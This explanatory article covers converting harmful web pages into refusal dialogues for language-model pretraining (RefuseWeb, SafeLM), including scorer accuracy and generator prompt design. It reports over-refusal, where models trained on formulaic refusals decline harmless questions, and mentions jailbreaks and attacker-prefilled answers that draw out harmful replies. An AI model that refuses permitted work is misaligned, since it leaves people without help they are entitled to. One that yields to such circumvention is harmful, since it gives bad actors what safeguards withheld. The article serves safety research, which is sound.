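# Converting harmful web documents into refusal dialogues for pretraining

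## What the conversion does and where it came from

Converting harmful web documents into refusal dialogues is a way of preparing text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a large language model. A developer has another language model turn a harmful page, such as a guide to committing fraud, into a short conversation. In it, a user asks for help with what the page describes, and an assistant declines and gives a reason. The developer then adds the conversation to the training text. The main published example is RefuseWeb, a dataset Maini, Goyal and colleagues built in *Safety Pretraining* (2025).

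### How a model learns from web text

A language model starts out with random weights and a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, much of it from web crawls. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's one task is to predict each token from the ones before it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write the standard objective as the log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a document $x$. Token by token, it comes to

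$$\log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

where $x_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $x_{<j}$ is everything before it. Training adjusts the weights to raise this sum across the whole corpus. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the text is true, legal or kind. A bread recipe and a scam tutorial count alike, and a model that gets good at predicting either one has acquired some of what it takes to write it.

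This stage produces a base model, which continues text. Given the opening lines of a scam tutorial, it will tend to write the next ones, because similar lines followed such openings in the corpus. It can also continue a transcript in which an assistant answers a user, but that assistant does not yet have a settled character. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws from when a prompt puts it in a particular role.

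Developers usually set the model's role in post-training. They fine-tune the model on example conversations, including some in which the assistant refuses harmful requests, and often follow this with reinforcement learning or a related method that rewards preferred answers. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as happening mainly in post-training, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same of most production systems.

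This order is practical for two reasons. A refusal needs a request and a speaker whose job is to answer it, and ordinary web pages seldom contain both. Late training also takes far less computing to repeat. In the experiments of Tice and colleagues, producing one base model of 6.9 billion parameters took about 550 billion tokens and 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. The supervised fine-tuning that followed took about 4 billion tokens, with 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million conversations. A developer who dislikes how the model refuses can redo the fine-tuning without repeating the pretraining.

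### Four things to do with a harmful document

All of this leaves open what to do with the scam tutorial itself, which sits in the crawl before any training begins. Take an invented forum post, with placeholders where a real one would have usable detail:

> I've had three pairs of free headphones this year. Order from one of the big shops, wait till it shows as delivered, then tell support the box was empty. They'll ask for [TYPE OF PROOF]. Send them [METHOD OF FAKING IT]. Leave [NUMBER] weeks before you try the same shop again. They're terrified of bad reviews, so they never push back.

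If the developer keeps the post, the model learns that some shops refund without much checking, but it also learns the method and the bragging tone. The developer can also keep the post and put a warning marker in or beside it, so that the model connects this kind of writing with the marker.

Li and colleagues report that deleting harmful documents is the most common of the methods that act during pretraining. Deletion means the model gets no practice in writing such documents. Korbak and colleagues found that this filtering worked well against bad output, but on two of their three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried. Sam and colleagues argue that a model trained without harmful material may understand it poorly, and so be more likely to comply with a harmful request.

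Deleting harmful information from the training data also doesn't guarantee that a model can't infer it. Li and colleagues trained small models (135 million parameters) on a toy world of made-up medical facts. They removed every statement that led from a harmful outcome back to the drug that causes it, but left in the ordinary statements about side effects. The models could still infer the drug from the outcome, and they gave a harmful answer about 31% of the time when an attacker supplied the first words of the answer. Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought that rate close to zero, but accuracy on innocent questions fell from 73% to 54%.

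In rephrasing, a language model keeps the facts of the post but rewrites them as explanatory text, such as a textbook page on refund fraud, with a warning attached to each sensitive point. Maini and colleagues call this recontextualization. A model trained on the result still learns that the fraud exists, roughly how it works and why it does damage. It cannot learn from such a page how to answer somebody who wants help committing the fraud, because the page contains no such request. In the toy world of Li and colleagues, rewriting did worse than deletion under the same attack, at 43%. Their rewrites came from a fixed template that called the outcome dangerous and kept the connection to the drug, so the result is weak evidence about careful rephrasing by a capable model, but it does show that information remains usable after a warning is added.

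The remaining option is to convert the post into a refusal dialogue. This is how it would go for the headphones.

The post first gets a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Suppose it scores 5 (the score, like the rest of this example, is invented). The developer then gives the post to the generator, the language model that does the rewriting, and instructs it to write one request and one refusal. For the user's turn, the generator writes: "My new headphones arrived today and they're fine. Write me a message telling the shop the box was empty, so I get the money back and keep them." For the assistant's turn, it writes: "I can't help with that message. The headphones did arrive, so claiming they didn't would be fraud, and the shop would carry the loss. If you've changed your mind about them, I can help you write a return request instead." A program labels the two turns, joins them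 into one short document, and puts it in the pretraining corpus in place of the post.

The refusal follows Sam and colleagues' description of the data. It declines, briefly says why, and offers a safe alternative where there is one. The request keeps the goods, the lie and the aim of the original post. This correspondence is the dialogue's grounding, and it distinguishes the method from asking a model to invent harmful requests. The request leaves out the faked proof and the waiting period. If the generator had copied them into the user's turn, the dialogue would contain a residual hazard, which is dangerous material that survives in a text meant to teach refusal.

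Conversion removes most of the information in the source document, so someone who read only the dialogue would learn little about refund fraud. The dialogue instead trains the model to predict a refusal in the assistant's turn after a request like this one. The training objective is still next-token prediction, so the method can run inside pretraining without changing the algorithm. Under the unmodified objective, the model also learns to predict the user's harmful request.

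Conversion is best suited to the most harmful documents because they contain the least worth keeping. Sam and colleagues make the same point in describing the RefuseWeb recipe, which converts only the most harmful examples.

### Earlier work

This method draws on two lines of research. The first studied whether a model could see bad text in pretraining without learning to produce it. Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters, small even at the time, on 3.3 billion tokens under several objectives. The best objective, conditional training, kept all the text. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned both kinds of text, and at generation time the developer started the prompt with the "good" marker. The output's average offensiveness score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011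 with conditional training.

They also compared this with the usual approach of training a model on everything first and correcting it later. The model that had the markers from the beginning scored 0.0013 for leaks of personal data, where lower is better. A model that trained normally for half the data and then switched to the markers scored 0.0018, even though half the training budget is a far larger share than developers normally spend on fine-tuning. These experiments did not include requests that a model could refuse. The undesirable outputs were insults, personal details and badly formatted Python code.

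The other line of work began with *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), which aimed to save money on pretraining and did not address safety. Maini, Seto and colleagues had an off-the-shelf model of 7 billion parameters rewrite web pages in four styles: in words simple enough for a toddler, in the style of Wikipedia, in terse and difficult language, or as questions and answers. They rewrote passages of at most 300 tokens, because longer ones tended to lose information, and mixed the results with the originals in equal amounts. This made pretraining on a noisy web corpus about three times faster.

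The useful idea for refusals was the division of labour. Earlier synthetic training text had come from large models writing out of their own knowledge, which was expensive and tended to reflect whatever topics the prompts happened to cover. When a real page supplies the content, a small model can do the writing, and the collection inherits the variety of the web. The question-and-answer style already turned a page written in one voice into an exchange between two. Pointing the same machinery at harmful pages, and having the second voice decline, is a fairly short step. (Safer-Instruct, a 2023 method, had also worked backwards from harmful text to requests, but to make data for post-training.)

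Pratyush Maini is first author of both the rephrasing paper and the paper that took this step. The second paper came out in April 2025 and appeared at the NeurIPS conference that year.

### Why put refusals in pretraining at all

Maini and colleagues base their case on the claim that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them in pretraining. Roughly, they reason that raw web text builds the ability to write harmful things, and post-training teaches the model to refuse certain requests without removing that ability. Further training can then bring the old behaviour back, even if it is benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless data such as school mathematics. If the model has practised refusing throughout pretraining, the refusals should be harder to remove.

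In a talk that KIAC's *Safety Pretraining* (2025) summarises, Sachin Goyal, another of the paper's authors, compared training a model to bringing up a child. Children grow up under supervision and learn about dangerous subjects at school, with context, but models train on the raw web and then, at the end, on a small dataset meant to teach them to behave. The analogy fits the method loosely, because schools introduce hard subjects in a deliberate order, whereas the original recipe, as Sam and colleagues point out, applied its changes uniformly from the start of training.

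The first half of the argument has independent support. Tice and colleagues cite work on "alignment elasticity", models' tendency to resist further training and drift back to what they learned in pretraining. Sam and colleagues, all five of whom also worked on the RefuseWeb paper, cite findings that post-training often affects only the first few tokens of a response.

The survival of bad habits through post-training does not prove that good ones will survive, and the evidence on good ones is mixed. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, making up about 1% of the corpus, and then gave all their models identical post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the extra documents still chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained without them, in 9% of test scenarios against 34%. But adding the documents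 only in the last tenth of base-model training captured most of the benefit, which counts against the view that the earliest tokens matter most.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the pretraining documents for models of up to 3 billion parameters. Models that had the reflections from the first token made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models that got them only in midtraining, the last stage of pretraining. Adding them only in midtraining worked as well or better for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Refusal dialogues are surely closer to jailbreak resistance than to unfamiliar moral dilemmas.

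The strongest evidence against assuming that what a model learns first will override later training comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a large model on 190 million tokens of documents about following a charter of rules when assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on examples in which the charter and profit always favoured the same choice. Afterwards, the model followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. When 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples favoured profit instead, the figure dropped to 13%. The documents were about motives and were added late, so the result applies to refusal dialogues only by analogy.

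### The SafeLM framework

RefuseWeb is one piece of a larger recipe. Maini and colleagues describe four steps:

- *Safety filtering*: a classifier scores web documents so that the developer can sort them.
- *Safety rephrasing*: a language model rewrites unsafe documents as explanatory text with context and warnings.
- *Native refusal*: the most harmful documents become the refusal dialogues of RefuseWeb, and those dialogues in turn become moral education data, articles that explain the ethical point in the third person with no user or assistant in sight.
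- *Harmfulness tagging*: a special marker goes into unsafe text at random positions, about one in twenty.

The marker comes directly from the "good" and "bad" labels of 2023. After training, a search procedure called SafeBeam can use it as the model writes, dropping any candidate continuation after which the marker is a likely next token.

This work produced SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the architecture of SmolLM2, a small open model. On their project page, Maini and colleagues call it "natively safe before any RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of post-training). In June 2026, Li and colleagues described it as the only publicly available safety-pretrained model. Minder and colleagues released another that August, after using the SafeLM classifier to score about 500 million documents for it. SafeLM also has an instruction-tuned version, which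 was trained on the usual safety examples in post-training as well as the refusals in pretraining.

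## Choosing which documents to convert

In the SafeLM recipe, the safety score alone decides a document's treatment, and the generator works with whatever the scorers send it.

### The scoring rubric

Maini and colleagues wrote a prompt that defines the six scores. A language model uses this prompt to rate how suitable a document is for the general public, and assigns the highest score for which the document meets at least one criterion. The model also adds a reason of a few words, such as "hate speech" or "financial advice".

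| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe, suitable for children | Keep |
| 1 | Mild swearing, mentions of alcohol, mild romance | Rephrase |
| 2 | Minor insults, casual medical, legal or financial advice, passing mentions of politics or religion | Rephrase |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, moderate violence, brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime | Rephrase |
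| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to illegal activity, encouragement of self-harm or violence | Refusal dialogue |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal or harmful acts, personal data disclosed without consent | Refusal dialogue |

The invented headphones post would score 5 because it contains instructions for fraud. The prompt's own worked example, a single sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government, scores 4 with the reason "illegal activity". That sentence describes no method, and it is hard to say what a user would request based on it. The rubric ranks documents by how unsuitable they are for a general audience and has no criterion for whether someone could ask an assistant for what they contain.

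The line between 3 and 4 makes sense for instructions, but less sense for a detailed history of a crime. A brief mention of a crime scores 3 and a detailed one scores 4, and a rephrased page of instructions would have trouble keeping the detail safely. Maini and colleagues similarly argue that rephrasing cannot cover the most toxic material, so the model should see a firm refusal there instead.

### Two scorers and the higher score

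GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, produced the reference scores by applying the rubric to a sample of FineWeb, a cleaned web crawl. (The paper sometimes names GPT-4, but Sam and colleagues, who reused the scores, also name GPT-4o-mini.) For the whole corpus, Maini and colleagues used two scorers they could run themselves.

One is Qwen 2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, which reads the same prompt. The other is gte-base, a 137-million-parameter embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that roughly represents what it is about. The researchers added a layer that maps those numbers to the six scores, and trained the result on scored examples. They list the training data as 30,000 FineWeb documents, 3,000 posts from the forum 4chan, 3,000 pieces of machine-written hate speech and 3,000 toxic comments, although elsewhere they put the total at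 10,000. At least two of the three toxic additions are collections of abuse, so they gave this scorer more examples of insults than of fraud guides.

Most FineWeb documents score 0, and a scorer could look accurate by answering 0 every time. To prevent this, the researchers gave more weight to mistakes on documents with a higher score:

$$L = \sum_{i:\,s_i = 0} \ell_i \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i:\,s_i > 0} \ell_i$$

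Here $s_i$ is the reference score of document $i$, $\ell_i$ is the scorer's loss on it, and $\lambda$ is the extra weight. They set $\lambda$ to 100 for the larger embedding models they tried. Raising $\lambda$ catches more unsafe documents but also flags more harmless ones, and they leaned towards catching more of the unsafe ones.

The embedding model reads only 512 tokens at a time. A program therefore cuts a longer document into chunks $c_1, c_2, \dots$, scores each chunk, and keeps the highest result. The final score of document $d$ is the higher of the two scorers' results:

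$$s(d) = \max\Big(s_{\text{Qwen}}(d),\ \max_k\, s_{\text{gte}}(c_k)\Big)$$

Keeping the highest chunk score helps catch a long forum thread with one dangerous paragraph, which an average would hide. But it also makes long harmless pages more likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose the scorer wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent (both assumptions are invented). A harmless page then has a 0.2% chance of being flagged if it has one chunk, and a chance of $1 - 0.998^{20}$, or about 3.9%, if it has twenty. A long page can also score 5 because of one quoted threat near the end, which a generator that sees only the opening would miss. Recording which chunk set the score and giving that chunk to the generator would solve this with little extra work.

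### How good the scores are

Maini and colleagues compared their scorers on documents held back from training, treating GPT-4o-mini's scores as correct. Recall is the share of documents GPT-4o-mini rated at or above a given score that the scorer also rated that high. Precision, which they do not report, is the share of flagged documents that were flagged correctly. F1 combines precision and recall, and they average it over all six scores. The table also includes two existing tools, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard and a profanity checker.

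| Scorer | F1 | Recall, score 1 and up | Recall, score 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | – | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard | – | 10% | 26% |
| gte-base | 0.41 | 77% | 68% |
| gte-large | 0.45 | 89% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.35 | 89% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.33 | 90% | 78% |
| Higher of Qwen and gte-base | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |

The existing tools did very badly. Taking the higher of the two scores raised recall to 95% for documents with a reference score above 0, but lowered F1 below what gte-base achieved alone. The combination also over-scores documents whose reference score is 0.

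These are the wrong measurements for choosing documents to convert. Conversion starts at a score of 4, and the comparison has no threshold higher than 3. Recall also doesn't measure over-scoring, since a program that gave every document a 5 would have perfect recall. Llama 3.1-8B has the best recall in the last column, but Maini and colleagues found that the Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to documents that GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers scored 0.

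One of these was a cheerful article about a computer science student who built robotic sunglasses from a light sensor and a small motor. It opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire and about a glowing ball in the sky that sends out radiation. Llama 3.1-8B gave it a 4, for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". About a quarter of the Llama models' answers were not in the required format, so the researchers wrote the start of each answer themselves. This may have contributed to the score, because it left the model no room to reason before the structured answer.

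### What a false alarm costs

Maini and colleagues took the higher score to keep unsafe text out of the part of the corpus they treated as safe. This is a good rule for that purpose, and for deletion generally, because a missed document goes into training with its instructions intact, while a false alarm removes only one harmless page out of many millions. Tice and colleagues made the same tradeoff when they removed text about AI from their corpus. Their keyword filter favoured recall over precision and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. They replaced the removed text with other documents, and all their final models performed comparably on tests of general ability.

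Rephrasing also tolerates false alarms fairly well. Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a smaller relative of the model in the final pair, gave a page of Christmas worksheets for preschoolers a 3 for "illegal activity". Rephrasing the page because of that score would only have added an overly serious text about Christmas worksheets to the corpus.

The trade-off is different at the threshold for conversion, where scoring a document too high is worse than scoring it too low. If a fraud guide scores 3 when it should have scored 5, it still goes to the rephrasing step, so the original stays out of the training data. If the sunglasses article scores 4, the generator must write a harmful request and a refusal with nothing harmful to base them on. It might write a dialogue in which a user asks how to connect a light sensor to a motor and an assistant declines because of the radiation, which would train the model to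 refuse a harmless question. Or it might invent a request about hurting somebody with radiation. That could be a good refusal dialogue, but it wouldn't be based on the page.

The difference can be put as a rule. Let $a$ be the cost of acting on a document that is not severe, $b$ the cost of failing to act on one that is, and $p$ the probability that the document is severe. Acting is worthwhile when

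$$p\,b > (1-p)\,a, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

For deletion, $a$ is small. If, for illustration, missing a severe document is 20 times as bad as losing a harmless page, the developer should delete anything with more than about a 5% chance of being severe. For conversion, if making a bad refusal dialogue does as much harm as missing the chance to make a good one, the developer should convert only documents that are more likely than not to be severe.

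A scorer that sounds accurate can easily fail that standard, because severe documents are rare. Take an invented corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 1% are severe. The scorer finds 90% of the severe documents and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.90 = 9{,}000 \text{ correct selections}$$

$$990{,}000 \times 0.01 = 9{,}900 \text{ wrong selections}$$

The developer would have 18,900 dialogues, and 52% of them would come from documents that should not have gone to the generator.

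Now suppose the developer converts a document only if both scorers give it at least a 4, and that this lowers recall to 70% and false alarms to 0.1% (also invented). The developer then selects 7,000 documents correctly and 990 wrongly. This loses 2,000 good dialogues but removes 8,910 bad ones, and most of the severe documents left out will still be rephrased, because one scorer will have rated them high enough. So the developer should use the higher score to decide which documents may stay in their original form, and the lower score to decide which become refusals. A developer who can afford a stronger model could also have it reread the 18,900 documents from the first selection, which are less than 2% of the corpus.

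Measurements on a real corpus look worse than the invented ones. Minder and colleagues audited the classifier released with SafeLM, which uses only gte-large rather than the pair of scorers used for RefuseWeb. They ran it on Dolma 3, another large pretraining corpus, and had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore a sample of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that the classifier scored 5, Claude gave a 5 to only 2.7% and a 0 or 1 to 61%. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, search engine spam, chemical safety data sheets and source code. Claude gave a lower score to 98% of the documents that the classifier scored 4. The classifier gave 4s and 5s about equally often, each to roughly 1% of documents. If Claude was right, at least four in five of the documents that this classifier would have sent for conversion belonged below the threshold.

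RefuseWeb's error rate may be lower than this, because FineWeb's cleaning probably removes much of the spam and machine-written records, and Claude may be more lenient than the model whose scores the classifier learned to copy. Still, the classifier would have to be much better on FineWeb for even half its selections to be right. Minder and colleagues could tolerate the errors because a false positive in their method only added a short moral reflection to a harmless page, and they were already adding reflections to a random sample of harmless pages.

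### Harmful documents that imply no request

Even with a perfect scorer, the generator would receive some unsuitable documents. Hate speech and leaked personal data both score 5, like the fraud guide, but neither explains how to do anything. Before converting a document, a developer needs to know what user request it could answer and whether an assistant should decline that request.

When a document is abusive, the user in the dialogue can ask for more of the same. For example, the generator can turn a thread of insults about an ethnic group into the request "Write a post telling [GROUP] they don't belong in this town." Maini and colleagues evidently expected such requests, since their prompt for the generator lists harassment and discrimination among the kinds to write. These dialogues are worth having, but different threads of insults lead to much the same request, so it would be reasonable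 to limit how many are converted.

A page of leaked names and addresses is a poor candidate because the only thing specific to it is the personal data, which must stay out of the dialogue. The generator could still write "Find me the home address of [NAME]", but it could write that request without the page. It is better to delete such pages and create refusals about privacy from pages that teach people how to track somebody down.

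News reports about crime are harmful only in their subject. For example, a local newspaper's report on the trial of a couple who claimed refunds for 400 parcels they had received could well score 4, because it refers to illegal activity in detail. The generator might turn it into a sensible refusal to help with refund fraud, but the corpus would lose a decent news report in exchange for the dialogue. The generator might also write a dialogue in which the user asks what the couple did and the assistant declines to discuss it. Such pages should stay in the corpus, or be rephrased if they are gruesome. Maini and colleagues illustrate rephrasing with a similar page, which shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. Their generator rewrote it as a conversation between a parent and a child about racism.

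### Separating the subject from the intent

News reports and similar pages are common enough to outnumber harmful pages in the selection. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) sorts web pages into safe, topical and toxic. Topical pages discuss a harm, while toxic pages promote it or help with it. The paper used GPT-4 Omni to label a million pages from each of three corpora. In FineWeb, the source of RefuseWeb, 10.6% of pages were topical and 3.9% toxic. For hate and violence the figures were 3.5% and 0.3%, so a scorer that reacted only to the subject would pick more than ten topical pages for every toxic one. In the unfiltered Common Crawl, 3.4% of pages were topical and 4.1% toxic, and over half of the toxic pages were sexual. Cleaning a crawl seems to make the selection harder, because it keeps more news and health pages.

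These three labels suit the routing better than a single scale, since toxic pages are candidates for conversion and topical pages are not. They are still difficult to apply. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, the prompt identified toxic pages with 87% precision and 79% recall. Mendu and colleagues then trained HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters, to reproduce the prompt's labels. Its precision was 88% and its recall 81% overall, but they fell to 59% and 44% on hate and violence, and most of its false alarms were pages that only reported an incident. On illegal activity, the category with the fraud guides, they were 77% and 75%. Toxic pages made up a much larger share of the test set than they do of a crawl, so precision in real use could be much lower, for the same reason as in the invented corpus.

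False alarms also affect some groups of people more than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters for pretraining data and three guardrails, which are classifiers that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or place of origin. Two annotators read 500 of these sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. That percentage is not an estimate for the web, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

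The differences between groups are harder to dismiss. Stranisci and colleagues found that, among sentences at least one filter had flagged, the guardrail Qwen3Guard also flagged 68% of those mentioning transgender people and 44% of those mentioning cisgender people. If a developer deletes such sentences, the model reads less about transgender people. Converting them would put those mentions next to refusals, which is surely worse. The filters also missed private information, which none of the four was built to detect.

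Searching for phrases can cover a whole corpus instead of a sample. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) indexed 1.5 terabytes of web text in four languages and could run any search in under two seconds. But a phrase is weak evidence of intent. The list that Maini and colleagues used to count self-harm content includes "suicide hotline", which must appear on many pages that offer help. Search is more useful for correcting a scorer's repeated mistakes. Once a reviewer notices that domain registration records keep scoring 5, a search can find the rest.

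*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste et al., 2026) replaces the single score with 18 labels per document. One label rates safety on a five-step scale, with guidelines that distinguish discussing a harmful subject from promoting it. Others record personal data and the type of document. With these labels, a developer could look for harmful tutorials that contain no personal data, which is impossible with a single score from 0 to 5. The team has labelled over three billion documents, but it has checked its labelling models against Gemini 3 Pro, not people, and has not yet tested whether choosing data this way produces better models.

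Content filters on commercial models sometimes blocked Idahl and colleagues from labelling problematic documents for their training data, so they labelled a small number by hand. A developer who uses a commercial model to find pages for conversion may have the same trouble, and the blocked pages are likely to be among the most harmful.

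## Writing the prompt for the generator

The generator receives the text of each document that scored 4 or 5, along with a prompt of fewer than 150 words. The prompt, which Maini and colleagues print in an appendix, has an opening sentence and six numbered instructions. The paper describes the resulting dialogues only in general terms, so readers have to infer the likely effect of each instruction from its wording and from experiments on similar data.

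### The RefuseWeb prompt

The opening sentence sets the task of turning "potentially harmful content" into a constructive example of how to refuse. The word "potentially" allows for mistakes by the scorers, but the generator can't act on it because none of the instructions cover a document with nothing to refuse.

The generator must first turn the text into a dialogue between two people, User and Assistant. This adds the two roles that a web page lacks and gives them names that developers commonly use in post-training, though the team later replaced many of the names. Describing both speakers as people has a small drawback. People can take offence at a request, so the generator may write an assistant with hurt feelings when the developer wants one that simply declines.

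Next, the prompt requires the user to make a request "containing problematic elements from the original text". Its example categories are harassment and discrimination, malware and hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, disinformation, sexual or adult content, and privacy. The quoted phrase ties the request to its source document, and the categories steer the generator towards things an assistant should decline. But a generator that follows the instruction literally will put the problematic elements of the headphones post into the request, including the lie about the empty box, the faked proof and the waiting period.

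The categories also don't match the scoring rubric well. A document can score 4 because it encourages self-harm, spreads extremist beliefs or gives dangerous medical advice, but the list mentions none of these. The generator could still write a suitable request, because the list is open-ended and "physical harm" can be read broadly. The reply is a bigger problem, because somebody who asks for help with hurting themselves needs concern and a way to reach help, while the rest of the prompt is about turning people down gracefully.

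The assistant's turn must be a polite but firm refusal with an explanation. Firmness matters because a model can easily write a reply that opens with a warning and then helps anyway. The refusal should also be educational and demonstrate "boundary-setting", a term from advice about personal relationships. Both requirements probably make the reply longer, and asking for boundary-setting may lead the assistant to talk about what it is comfortable with.

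The fifth instruction divides the refusal into parts. The assistant should acknowledge the request without judging the person, state that it can't fulfil it, briefly explain the problem, suggest an alternative if appropriate, and stay respectful throughout. An obedient generator might write this about the headphones (an invented example):

> I understand you'd like your money back, but I can't help with this. Giving a company false information is dishonest and can have serious consequences. If you're unhappy with your purchase, I'd encourage you to contact customer service about your options.

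The reply has all the parts, but it could answer a request about almost any kind of consumer fraud, and its second sentence could answer any request.

This sameness can make a model refuse harmless questions. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with refusals. They kept the requests the same and varied how the refusals were put together. Then they tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless questions that resemble them, like "How do I blow up a balloon?" These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with MaliciousInstruct as the harmful test set:

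| Refusals in the training data | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reason | 40% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 45% | 4% |
| Refusal statement in 15 wordings, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason, then refusal statement | 56% | 4% |
| Reason only | 65% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 75% | 5% |

A fixed opening did damage even when it was friendly and had nothing to do with safety. Kim and Kim think the model learns to connect the opening with surface features of the request, such as a risky word. To test this, they added the refusal statement only to training examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "money", the model answered 36% of harmless money questions, down from 60%.

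The RefuseWeb instructions are likely to produce this kind of opening because they put the acknowledgement and the statement of inability before the reason. The reason is the most valuable part. Models that learned from bare refusal statements gave in to jailbreaks more often than models that had also seen reasons (25% against 21% for Llama, 27% against 16% for Mistral-7B). The effect of a fixed opening may be weaker when the refusals are scattered through a pretraining corpus than when they make up a fifth of a small fine-tuning set, but putting the reason first takes no extra work.

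The last instruction is to show positive handling of uncomfortable situations. It repeats much of the advice on boundary-setting, but it applies to the whole dialogue and so is likely to affect the ending. The generator may add a user who thanks the assistant and promises to reconsider. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten collections of counselling conversations and found that synthetic ones often achieve the overall shape their makers aim for. In real peer-support chats, 67% of the people seeking help ended on a positive note, compared with 84% in a synthetic collection whose conversations stopped at a farewell or some encouragement. If the users in the training data always accept a refusal at once, the model gets no practice with users who argue.

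### What the prompt leaves open

The most serious omission is that nothing limits the detail in the user's request, which affects both grounding and residual hazard.

The prompt sets no length limit. Minder and colleagues capped their moral reflections at 128 tokens, with an average of 53, and still tried to get the generator to reason about why something was wrong. A short refusal should therefore have room for a proper reason.

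The generator also determines the number of turns. Sam and colleagues describe the results as pairs of requests and refusals, which suggests that most of the dialogues have a single exchange. A single exchange is a sensible default because *DialogueForge* (2025), a study of simulated conversations between people and chatbots, found that quality falls as the conversation gets longer. A developer who wants dialogues in which the user pushes back after a refusal should ask for them in a separate prompt.

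For personal data, the wording is worse than no instruction at all. Privacy is one of the listed categories, and on a page of leaked addresses, the problematic elements are the addresses. A generator that followed the instruction literally would repeat somebody's home address in the user's turn.

The prompt also gives the generator no way to reject a harmless page, and the audit of the SafeLM classifier suggests that many such pages could reach this stage. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a simple solution in a prompt for rewriting training documents. If the generator can't turn a draft into something coherent, it writes only UNSUITABLE, and the program tries up to two more times before dropping the draft.

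The exit word would work for refusal dialogues, but retrying after it would be a mistake, because each retry gives the generator another chance to turn a harmless page into a dialogue. For illustration, suppose the generator recognises a harmless page 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. With one attempt, 20% of harmless pages become dialogues. With up to three attempts, about 49% do ($1 - 0.8^3$).

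### How the team revised its rephrasing prompts

Maini and colleagues don't describe any revisions to the refusal prompt, but they do explain how they arrived at their prompts for rephrasing.

They first had Llama-3.1-70B summarise the main points of a text, with context for sensitive themes and no explicit details. The results were over-sanitised and often skipped critical information. They then told the model to rephrase the text, emphasise its educational context and begin with a disclaimer. This improved the context, but the output was sometimes too verbose and still left out key points.

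The prompt that worked described a teacher who had to cover a very sensitive topic with young students and needed a script to read aloud. The generator had to keep every idea and as much knowledge as possible, while filtering out what could do harm. Every sentence had to be safe even out of context, and every sensitive idea needed an explanation beside it.

The team also used GPT-4o to write ideal versions of some texts. They showed it a prompt and the weaker output another model had produced, and asked how to change the prompt to get closer to the ideal. They used several source texts so that the prompt wouldn't suit only one. They give no scores for the three versions of the prompt, so the evidence that the last one was better is their own reading of the output.

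A refusal prompt could go wrong in the same ways. If the developer only says to avoid explicit details, the generator may write "How can I do something dishonest to a shop?", which hardly anybody would ask. The developer also has to say what to keep, which in the headphones example is the goods, the lie and the aim. Requiring an educational refusal could cause the same verbosity as requiring a disclaimer, so a length limit would help.

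The rule that each sentence must be safe out of context can't apply unchanged to the user's turn, because that turn is supposed to be a harmful request. A workable substitute is to forbid any sentence that teaches a reader how to carry out the act.

As a side effect of the teacher's script, all seven final styles in the appendix, including a podcast, a textbook chapter and a video for children, address middle school students. A scenario that improves the output of one prompt can set the tone for billions of tokens. The team still got some variety by choosing a style at random for each document. RefuseWeb has one prompt, so its variety has to come from the source documents and the replacement names.

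### One call or two

The RefuseWeb prompt makes the generator write both turns in one call. Alternatively, one model could read the source document and write the request, and another model, which sees only the request, could write the reply.

*Safer-Instruct* (2023) is a precedent for the two-call design. Ordinary instruction tuning raises $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of a response $y$ given an instruction $x$. *Safer-Instruct* instead raised $P(x \mid y)$, training a model to infer an instruction from a text. Given hate speech, for example, the model could generate an instruction that might have led to it. After filtering out poor instructions, *Safer-Instruct* prompted a separate expert model with the rest to get good responses.

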